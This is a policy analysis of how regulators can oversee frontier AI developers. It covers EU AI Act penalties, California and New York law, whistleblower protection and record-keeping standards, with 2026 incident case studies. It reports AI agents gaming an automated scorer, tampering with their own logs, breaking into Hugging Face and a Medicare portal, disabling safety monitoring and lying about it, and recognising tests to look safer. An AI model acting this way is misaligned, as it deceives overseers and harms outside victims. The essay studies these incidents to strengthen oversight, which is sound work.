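Assessors working inside a company can follow up unexpected findings. With access to internal messages, they can ask why a team abandoned an experiment that they might never have heard about from the finished test report. They can also compare what the company tells the public with what its employees tell each other, which they can't do from a system card or a written reply to the Commission.

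METR is in a weaker position than a bank examiner, who works for the government and has a legal right to inspect banks, because METR's access depends on an arrangement with the company it assesses. An assessor that expects to negotiate another agreement next year may hesitate to publish a damaging report, even if nobody has asked it to hold back. A company has good reasons to remove details that would help someone steal or misuse a model, but readers of the published report cannot tell whether a missing paragraph described a security flaw or something that would embarrass the company. Publishing the number of redactions and a general reason for each would help them judge.

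Delay can make an assessor's report less useful. If the assessor finds a fault a week before a model's release and publishes three months later, officials can still learn from the report, but customers will have been using the model for most of that time. The assessor could avoid the delay by privately telling a regulator at once, if its agreement with the company allows this.

### Employees who raise concerns

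Employees often know about a problem before any assessor. California's SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, the developer cannot punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague. The same protection covers reports that the developer has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In the EU, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had legal protection since August 2026.

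These rules protect disclosures to particular recipients. A private evaluator such as METR is not on SB 53's list, even though safety staff may talk to evaluators every week. An employee who tells METR about a danger may therefore have less protection than one who tells the attorney general.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. The company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The Associated Press reports both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety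 researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company needs rules about sensitive information, and an employee could break them while discussing a real danger. But the effect on other employees does not depend entirely on who is right. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If colleagues now think that talking to an evaluator could get them fired, they will say less to the assessors who arrived in November.

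A clearer rule would reduce uncertainty for both sides. A developer and its assessors could agree in writing which staff may speak to the assessors, what those staff may share, and who decides in doubtful cases. Legislators could also add accredited evaluators to the list of protected recipients, though they would have to decide which evaluators to accredit.

### Models that recognise a test

Even an independent tester with full access can get a misleading result if the model behaves differently during tests. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, the text it writes while working through a problem.

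A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *m* be the rate at which a model misbehaves in ordinary use and *a* the share of tests it recognises. If it always behaves well when it recognises a test and otherwise acts as usual, the measured rate is

measured rate = (1 − *a*) × *m*

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60 per cent of tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 4 per cent. If a later version recognises 90 per cent, the measured rate will fall to 1 per cent. The later version will look four times as safe, although its behaviour in ordinary use has not changed.

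The real effect may be smaller, because a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. In tests reported in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card (2025), Anthropic suppressed the model's internal activity linked to recognising tests, and the model then misbehaved more often in some of them. This suggests that recognition had inflated some of its scores. A regulator with only customer access could not run this experiment, because it requires access to the model's internals.

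A surprise inspection keeps staff from preparing, but a model can still recognise a test from its content, such as an implausible company or an overly convenient temptation. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, or replay tasks that real customers have already given a model. They can also examine a random sample of ordinary use, which avoids the problem if the model has no sign that anyone will check. But the developer holds those records, and they contain customers' private information. A regulator might draw the sample itself, so that the developer does not choose the cases, and let the developer remove names from it.

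A model can evade monitoring even when the developer keeps every word of its reasoning, because it may not write its plan down clearly. Officials who ask only whether a company monitors its models will not learn whether the monitor catches most misbehaviour or very little.

### Records that lack the relevant fact

A complete and honest record can also be useless for a legal decision if it lacks the fact on which the decision depends. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* sets out a test called *evidentiary adequacy*, which applies to yes-or-no findings about particular events, such as whether protected data left a company's systems. A record passes the test only if some procedure could derive the correct answer from its contents. No such procedure exists if two histories would leave identical records but require different answers.

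The report argues that a record therefore needs both *typing* and the *relations* between events on which the answer depends. Typing links each event to the relevant legal category, for example by marking a file as protected data. Relations include whether a message was derived from a file, or whether a permission was still valid when an agent used it.

Its main example involves two AI agents in one company. Agent A is allowed to read confidential documents about a planned merger, and agent B is allowed to send messages to the company's traders. A log shows that A read a document at 10:00 and B sent a message at 10:05, both with permission. The company broke its rule against sharing such information if B's message drew on what A had read, but not if B was passing on a public news story. The log would be the same in either case, so an investigator would also need a record of where B's information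 came from and a label showing that A's source was confidential.

The same problem arises with human oversight. A log can show that an agent deleted a database at 14:00, but not whether anyone had the authority and time to stop it. Recording more deletions in more detail, or preventing secret changes to the log, would not help because neither would add the missing information.

The criterion can be applied to California's rule on deceptive models, although the report does not discuss that rule. Whether a developer must report a deception depends partly on whether it happened during a test designed to bring out such behaviour. If the company's records do not show which sessions were tests and what each test was for, an investigator may be unable to tell months later. The developer could then avoid reporting the deception by describing the session as such a test afterwards. Requiring companies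 to label each test before it begins would make that much harder.

Evidentiary adequacy is necessary but not sufficient for a useful record. A company can attach false labels or leave out awkward events, and some information passes through channels that nobody records, as when a person reads one screen and types into another. The criterion also does not cover judgements such as whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, which is the hardest question under the AI Act.

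The argument is logically persuasive, but nobody yet knows how often missing labels and relations cause trouble in practice. The report describes a planned study, which has no results yet, that would give three groups of experts the same cases with different records: a plain log, a log that also shows where information came from, and a log with both that history and legal labels. If experts with the plain log did as well as those with the fullest record, the criterion would be false or trivial for such cases. Meanwhile, regulators can apply the criterion with little effort by taking each trigger in their incident rules and asking a developer to show which entry in its records would establish whether the trigger had been met.

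## Changing the behaviour of frontier AI developers

A regulator that has established a breach still has to get the developer to change its behaviour. Officials can question the company in public, order it to take specific steps, fine it, or take its model off the market. The European Commission has all these powers over frontier AI developers. California and New York rely mainly on fines. The White House Accord relies on the companies to keep their promises.

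### The EU's powers, from mildest to strongest

| Step | What the Commission needs first | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | A stated legal basis and purpose | The request sets a deadline |
| Structured dialogue, which can end in binding commitments | A company willing to offer something | No fixed period |
| Order to comply or to reduce a risk | For a systemic risk, an evaluation of the model | No fixed period |
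| Fine | Preliminary findings of an intentional or negligent breach | At least 21 days for the company's reply, then no deadline for a decision |
| Interim measure, such as keeping a model off the market | Urgency and first-sight evidence of a breach | Possible before formal proceedings open |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | A judgement that it is necessary and appropriate | No fixed period |

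A company that ignores a request for information, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, already risks a fine. Requests also bring publicity. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that Virkkunen mentioned the requests in a speech in Dublin on 14 October. She named no companies, but Euronews named OpenAI and Anthropic the same day. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and news of an investigation can worry investors long before any penalty.

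In a structured dialogue, a company can offer to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This is likely to be quicker than a contested case, and it lets the company's engineers propose a remedy they know how to carry out, though they may propose the cheapest one. The Commission can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments.

The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of order, called requests. The Commission can tell a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54 of the Act, which cover basic duties such as documenting a model. It can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The third kind of order tells the developer to reduce a systemic risk, but the Commission can use it only if the AI Office has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern". The duty to assess and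 mitigate systemic risks is in Article 55, which the order to comply with Articles 53 and 54 does not cover. The AI Office, which has a small staff, may therefore have to complete an evaluation before the Commission can order a company to deal with the dangers that the Act treats as most serious. The text does not require an evaluation before a withdrawal, even though that is a harsher measure.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act's rules, mishandling a request for information, disobeying an order or refusing access to a model. It must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the company made under the Code of Practice.

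*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The European Commission sends the company its preliminary findings, and the company can reply with up to 50 pages of written observations. The company's outside lawyers can inspect the Commission's file. If the Commission then imposes a fine, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission must act within five years of the breach, which is the main limit on delay. That period starts again with each step in the investigation, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court.

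The same regulation provides the quickest strong measure. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. At this stage it needs evidence that points to a breach, but not proof of one.

Even the early steps of enforcement have been slow in the first real test of the EU's AI Act. The agents' break-ins became public in July 2026, but the AI Office did not send its formal requests about them until 14 October, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, before the AI Office had finished assessing the replies. A developer can nearly always act sooner than a regulator if it wants to. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, while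 it was still reviewing its own records.

### Penalties in California and New York

Under California's SB 53, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026) lists the four grounds: failing to publish or submit a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own framework. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) notes that only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. A citizen or rival company that spots a breach can complain, but must rely on the attorney general to act.

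*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes such a complaint. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in September that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its latest models. If a court agreed that this broke OpenAI's own framework, the company could owe up to $1 million for each violation. The total would depend on whether the court counted each model, each missing document or the whole episode as one violation.

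New York's RAISE Act will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Governor Hochul's announcement when she signed it in December 2025. The bill the legislature passed would have allowed up to $10 million and $30 million.

Neither state law helped California much after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 15 November. The department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California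 AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims.

Public nuisance is an old and flexible legal doctrine, originally used for things like blocked roads and foul smells. It can apply to conduct that no AI statute covers, and a court can order the defendant to end the nuisance as well as pay. But cases are slow when the defendant fights them. A Californian public nuisance case against makers of lead paint began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. OpenAI will probably replace its models many times before a case that long ends.

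### Breaking the White House Accord

The White House Accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it commits no offence. The administration could criticise the company, buy less from it or ask Congress for a binding law. The six companies wrote many of their promises in general terms, so officials might also struggle to show that a company had broken one.

A company that breaks a promise can still be liable under other laws. American consumer law prohibits deceptive claims, so a company that advertised its compliance with the Accord while ignoring it could be sued over the advertising. California's claim that OpenAI deceived people about safety is similar. The risk of such lawsuits gives companies some reason to keep their public promises, but also a reason to make future promises vague.

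### No AI safety penalty so far

By early December 2026 the Commission had not imposed a fine, order or withdrawal on a frontier developer under the AI Act. The cases it was preparing against OpenAI and Anthropic would be the first. No court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53 either, and the RAISE Act had not taken effect.

Regulators have, however, used older laws to change developers' behaviour. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there, changed its privacy notices and age checks, and restored the service about four weeks later. In December 2024 the authority also fined OpenAI €15 million, which the company challenged in court. To issue the 2023 order, the authority only had to find a breach of data protection law and did not need to understand how the model worked.

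### Maximum fines and company revenues

A fine of 3 per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue for any company. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was about $13 billion. Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, reported about $403 billion for the same year in its annual results. A fine imposed in 2026 would be based on these figures, because the AI Act uses the previous year's turnover.

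| Maximum penalty | OpenAI | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $390 million, or 11 days' revenue | $12.1 billion, or 11 days' revenue |
| SB 53, $1 million for one violation | 40 minutes' revenue | 80 seconds' revenue |
| RAISE Act, $3 million for a repeated violation | 2 hours' revenue | 4 minutes' revenue |

The figure for Alphabet assumes the Commission counts the whole group's turnover. A fine in 2027 would be based on 2026 revenue, which is likely to be much higher for OpenAI. The €15 million alternative matters only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

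The maximum European fine is large enough for a board of directors to discuss, but it looks small beside what the companies are spending. The Information, a technology news site, estimated that Anthropic had signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments on that scale loses a great deal if a release slips by several months, and may prefer to pay a fine of 11 days' revenue. The expected fine is lower still, because it is the full amount multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

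The state penalties are too small to matter financially, but each is also a public finding that a company broke the law, which customers, insurers and other governments may take seriously.

### Published weights, work abroad and use before release

A model's *weights* are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. If a company publishes the weights and a regulator later orders a recall, the company can delete its own copy and its download page, but not the copies on other people's computers. A regulator therefore has to act before publication, when it knows least about how people will use the model. The EU has a further gap, because the AI Office's enforcement powers over models already on the market before August 2025 begin only in August 2027 (PPC Land, *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*).

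A company cannot escape the AI Act by moving its headquarters out of Europe, because its duties depend on where it offers its models, as the European Commission explains. But a company that keeps a model off the EU market could train and use it abroad without ever having to answer an order from Brussels, even if the model's agents attacked a computer in Paris. The strongest European sanction is to exclude a product from Europe, which has little effect on a company that already keeps its product out.

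A model's use inside the company is even harder to control, because a regulator cannot withdraw a product that nobody has released. The AI Act's research exemption, in Article 2(8), covers testing before a model reaches the market. Commission officials reportedly argue that the exemption no longer protects the developer once an escaped agent affects Hugging Face's users in the EU. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the planned cases told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The break-ins also happened before the Commission's power to impose fines took effect on 2 August, which may give the companies another argument.

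If the Commission's reading of the Act does not hold, the Act will apply to an escaped agent only when someone can link the escape to a model already on sale. If the reading holds, the Commission can punish an escape after it happens, but a developer may still train and test the next model without permission. In California, developers send the state summaries of internal risks, but CalMatters notes that these are exempt from the public records law, so outsiders cannot use them to pressure a company.

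### Who can stop a project

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, ask which person can stop a dangerous project while doing so still makes a difference. By their definition, a person has control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it and interrupt the work in time, and must answer for failing to do so. A person who can only warn, audit or publish does not have control.

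As far as Rosenbacke and colleagues can see, no leading developer has said who outside the company can stop any of its work. The evaluators inside Anthropic can inspect and publish, but a bank supervisor also has independent funding and a known series of increasingly strong measures, the strongest being the power to freeze a product or block a dividend. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI developers to pay into a common fund for supervisors with similar powers. A supervisor could halt a training run above a stated amount of compute, the release of a model above a stated level of capability, or the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment.

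The Commission has no clear power to do the first. It can already do something like the second within Europe, through an interim measure or a withdrawal. Whether it could do the third depends on how far the research exemption extends.

Since no law gives supervisors all these powers, Rosenbacke and colleagues would begin with contracts between developers and an independent body. They acknowledge that a contract "binds least when it matters most". Suppose a developer would owe $100 million for ignoring a supervisor's order to stop. If stopping would cause a month's delay costing $20 million, the developer will obey. If it would mean abandoning work worth $2 billion, the developer may pay the $100 million, withdraw from the contract or move the project to another country.

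Investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers could make leaving more expensive by dealing only with supervised developers. The stop powers could also take effect only after a certain number of developers had signed, so that none would have to accept them alone. But Rosenbacke and colleagues think lasting control of the most powerful systems will need a statute with licences, compulsory reporting and sanctions.

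A capped fine has a milder version of the same weakness. If a company disobeys a European order to withdraw a model, Article 101 again limits the penalty to a fine of at most 3 per cent of turnover. If the model is worth more than that to the company, it could still gain by keeping the model on sale, unless the Commission fined the company repeatedly or national authorities found other ways to block the model.

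A regulator with strong legal powers may not use them. Before Credit Suisse collapsed over a weekend in 2023, the Swiss financial regulator had expressed concerns about the bank for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest.

Someone with the authority to stop a system also needs a technical means of doing so. During the summer's incidents, OpenAI's managers had all the authority they needed to intervene. The company rebuilt a service that its agents had been using to communicate and wiped their message board, but when the evaluations restarted, the agents built a new board within days.

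*Who Can Say No?* supports its proposals mainly with comparisons, including comparisons to fifty older mechanisms such as juries and product recalls, and its authors admit that none of the comparisons fits AI completely. Three of its four authors also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. Their account of why contracts fail is more convincing than their hope that customers will reward the first developer to accept a supervisor, for which they offer little evidence.

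### Waymo and the Californian freeways

Driverless cars show how much easier it is to control a company that needs permission to operate. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, as Fortune reported that month in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

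According to Waymo, nobody was hurt and no cars collided. California could act before an injury because a company needs a permit to run driverless cars there, and the state can restrict that permit. In 2023 the state suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise about three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise soon stopped driverless trips nationwide.

The order was also narrow. Waymo's cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Officials could separate the dangerous use from the rest because it is easy to tell whether a car is on a freeway. It would be much harder to ban a language model from helping with cyberattacks while letting it help with network security, since the two tasks often use the same knowledge.

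A frontier developer does not need a permit to train a model, and bystanders cannot see an AI agent misbehave as they can a car on the road. An order against a car company also stays effective because the cars are physical objects in known places. The difference between the two regimes is partly technical, but it is also partly a choice, since legislators could have had the state license AI models in much the same way.

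A powerful effector can also do harm when officials misjudge a risk. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If its cars are that much safer on freeways too, a long ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. A quick, narrow and temporary order is therefore easier to justify than a permanent one.

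### The case for mild enforcement

Some people think regulators should use gentle methods while the rules are new. Mätzler, who represents AI companies, describes European supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative" and says it gave companies a chance to prepare. Regulators still depend on developers for most of what they know. A company that expects every admission to lead to a fine will let lawyers write its answers, and its engineers will stop explaining things. Officials also have few agreed tests, so an early order might force every company to adopt a safeguard that turns out to be useless.

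Cooperation has produced some results. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records, found break-ins by its agents and reported them. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

It is difficult to know how much of this was cooperation and how much was fear of something worse. OpenAI made its request after the break-in became public, in the same month that California announced its investigation. In the enforcement pyramid, mild measures work because the company believes that stronger ones may follow, but nobody has yet tested that belief on a frontier developer.

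The open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises calls for full enforcement, in which the Commission would go on from requesting information to evaluating models, removing them from the market and imposing fines. The Commission could still start gently, so the disagreement is about how long it should wait before escalating. A company can correct a missing copyright summary after months of letters without much harm to anyone. Waiting months is much riskier if agents are escaping their test environments, because the next escape may be worse.

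A modest early sanction might do more for future cooperation than a long exchange of letters or a record fine. For example, the Commission could fine a company a small amount for an incomplete answer. If the question was about something the Act clearly covers, the Commission would not have to settle the argument about research first. Other companies would learn that officials check the answers they receive.

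### Proposals in Congress

On 24 September 2026, Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that the bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. The board would evaluate risks and set enforceable standards, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

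A daily penalty suits a continuing breach, because the company saves money by stopping sooner. One violation would cost more than California's maximum after four days and about $91 million after a year. It would have to last more than four years to reach the European maximum for OpenAI. For Alphabet, a year-long violation would cost about two hours' revenue. A daily penalty is less effective against a single act, such as publishing dangerous weights, unless the law counts each day the weights remain available as part of the violation.

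A House discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years, but states could still regulate how people deploy and use AI. If Congress passed that draft without the Senate bill, developers could escape SB 53's penalties without facing federal ones.

The Senate had not scheduled a committee vote on the Schatz–Warner bill by early October. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it after 3 January 2027 unless it passes first. Its chances may be better in the new Congress because Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Voter surveys suggest that worries about AI and data centres were part of the reason they won. President Trump could still veto the bill.

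## Which component is weakest against frontier AI developers

In 2026, AI agents broke into outside computer systems several times while their developers were testing them or using them internally. These incidents tested standards, detectors and effectors together, so they are better evidence of where control fails than the text of the rules. The useful questions about each incident are which standard applied, who noticed the problem, when and from whom the authorities learned of it, what they did, and what changed.

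Each incident involved two control loops. In the inner loop, a developer sets limits for its agents, monitors them, and stops or retrains them when they misbehave. In the outer loop, a government regulates the developer in much the same way. An agent's escape is a failure of the inner loop. The outer loop has also failed if the government could not find out that the developer's containment was weak, or could not get the developer to fix it.

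### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. The agents turned an internal file-sharing service into a message board, exchanged tips there, found a way onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face. Most of the dates below come from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

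| Date | What happened | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw it, but testing continued |
| 27 June | Agents used the message board to move around OpenAI's network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 8–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face caught the attack and announced it on 16 July |
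| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data | OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate | Staff found evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its responsibility | The public learned who had done it |

OpenAI asked two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse part of the incident. They identified 1,200 agents that had used the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

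According to METR and Redwood, the agents could already produce the answers to the test, and were mostly trying to get the automated scorer to accept them as legitimately found. They attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked, and they altered logs of their own actions. Early reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. In the control model's terms, the agents were attacking a detector. Inside OpenAI, they also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

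Training, OpenAI's main effector, had sometimes strengthened behaviour it was meant to remove, which can happen when training relies on a faulty score. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program exploited a security flaw to read the original, copied the answer and received a reward for completing the task.

It is unclear whether the AI Act applied to the intrusion. European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a business group, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is on sale in Europe, so OpenAI has duties under the Act to secure it and report serious incidents. But OpenAI says the research model carried out most of the intrusion, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that these duties begin only when a company puts a model on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the Act's exemption for testing probably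 puts the intrusion outside its reporting rules.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the attack by 16 July, when it did not yet know the source. In *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Foo quotes a Commission official who said OpenAI told the Commission privately before the news became public. Benifei's complaint that the EU learned of the attack from a blog post therefore seems to be true of the Parliament at most.

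The Commission began with talks. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) shows that the Commission had formally asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information by 9 October, a few days before the date Faisal gives but still about eleven weeks after OpenAI's announcement. In the United States, 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena, and California later sued.

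OpenAI had changed its practices by then. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), it stopped developing and testing its most advanced models for two weeks and delayed the release of its Astra model. It also began to monitor its agents' reasoning and tool use more closely, and strengthened the barriers between test environments and the internet.

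### The Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then hacked a government website for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

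Nobody in the Australian government noticed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released at a senator's request.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI discovers the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI tells the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
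| The news reaches the Prime Minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that the agency, Services Australia, uses for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the security flaw on 15 September. The delay mattered even though the agent had finished its work months before, because anyone else who found the flaw could also have used it until staff started to fix it.

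Australia had no dedicated AI safety law that set a deadline for telling the government. General criminal and privacy laws may apply to unauthorised access by an AI system, a question the law firm Sparke Helmore has examined. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

Under a rule like the five-day deadline in the EU's Code of Practice, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by about 17 August, if it counted as serious. That would have shortened the delay by at least 24 days. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet found the breach.

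### Agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring

On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

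No outside victim could have raised the alarm, and as far as is known, outsiders first learned of the cases from OpenAI's announcement. No authority appears to have taken formal action over them. Without an explanation, it is hard to judge whether any fix will last.

The closest legal standard is probably the duty in California's SB 53 to report some cases of a model deceiving its developer. A company that judges such a case benign could reasonably decide that it does not raise the risk of catastrophe enough to require a report, and the state might never learn enough to disagree. This is an inference from the law's text, since no court has interpreted that part.

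### Which incidents become public

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June. The agents may have behaved worst in those months, or OpenAI may have searched those records most thoroughly.

The number of cases a company finds depends on how hard it looks. OpenAI reviewed billions of runs. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure and found three break-ins, and later a fourth, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. That is roughly one per 35,000 transcripts, but this rate cannot be compared with OpenAI's 19 cases because those include other kinds of misbehaviour.

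Suppose two companies each have 40 incidents a year. The first finds 20 and publishes them all, while the second finds four and publishes two. The more careful and open company looks ten times as dangerous to the public. A government that punished companies according to their published incidents would give them a reason to stop looking for incidents.

The victims also affect which incidents become known. Hugging Face, a technology company with skilled security staff, caught the attack itself, whereas Services Australia needed an email from OpenAI to find out. Break-ins also tend to leave traces on the victim's computers, but a model that gave someone useful advice about a weapon, or manipulated a customer, might leave none.

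Even the independent evidence about Hugging Face is incomplete. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, so they did not assess how staff handled the warnings in May and June. For that period, outsiders depend mainly on OpenAI's own report.

These gaps probably bias any diagnosis. Undetected incidents are missing, so information-gathering looks better than it is. Standards and effectors may look worse than they are, since the ​evidence also omits dangerous practices that companies abandoned because of a rule or the threat of a fine.

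### The case for information-gathering

The incidents support at least four answers to the question of which component is weakest, meaning the one most worth improving. Nobody appears to have published them as formal arguments, so the premises below are reconstructions. The first argument is about what authorities know:

1. An authority can correct only the problems it knows about.
2. Authorities know mostly what developers tell them about their models.
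3. Developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, or report it late.
4. Therefore, better information would add most to control.

The Medicare breach supports this argument well, because neither the developer nor the government knew about it for weeks. The Commission's November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which Uuk summarises, also support it. Four months after OpenAI's announcement, officials were still asking for basic facts such as the number of incidents.

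The answer to their question about whether new models are harder to monitor would help them judge how far to trust the other replies. If a company's monitoring misses most misbehaviour, even an honest count of its incidents will be too low.

Information-gathering was also the first component to fail under pressure. The agents in the July intrusion tampered with their logs, and those in the October cases weakened the monitoring. Earlier research on gaming mostly concerned managers who distorted figures to protect their jobs. In these cases, a developer's software distorted the records, whether or not anyone at the company wanted to hide anything.

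However, OpenAI and the Commission had the information and did not use it. OpenAI's staff saw agents on the internet in May and received an alert on 27 June, eleven days before the main attack began. The Commission knew about the intrusion by 21 July, but Stanciuc reports that it had only asked questions by early December. More reports might not have led either organisation to act.

Küsters makes a related point about monitoring what agents write as they reason. A reviewer may easily spot a problem in one agent's record, but a company has to flag problems across millions of them. This is a good objection to collecting more data of the same kind, but a weaker one to hiring people who can interpret the data or giving officials a way to check a developer's account.

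### The case for standard-setting

Another argument begins with the difficulty of calling anything a breach:

1. Officials can establish a breach only by comparing conduct with a standard.
2. Current standards mostly refer to the developer's own plans, and may not cover testing.
3. The known break-ins happened during testing or internal use.
4. Therefore, clearer and broader standards would add most to control.

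The Hugging Face intrusion is the best evidence for this view. European officials and the companies may spend months arguing about whether the AI Act applies before anyone decides whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether to update the Act. Its exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but it is unclear how the Act treats a test meant to stay in a closed environment that an agent takes into the real world.

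One might reply that nobody needs a new standard to know that an AI agent should not hack a government website, since most countries already prohibit unauthorised access to computers. The conduct in the Medicare case was plainly unacceptable even without an AI law.

Computer crime laws usually require that a person meant to gain access, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, no human directed the individual steps of the July intrusion. Such laws also deal with the break-in rather than the weak containment that allowed it. The missing component was a standard for running tests safely.

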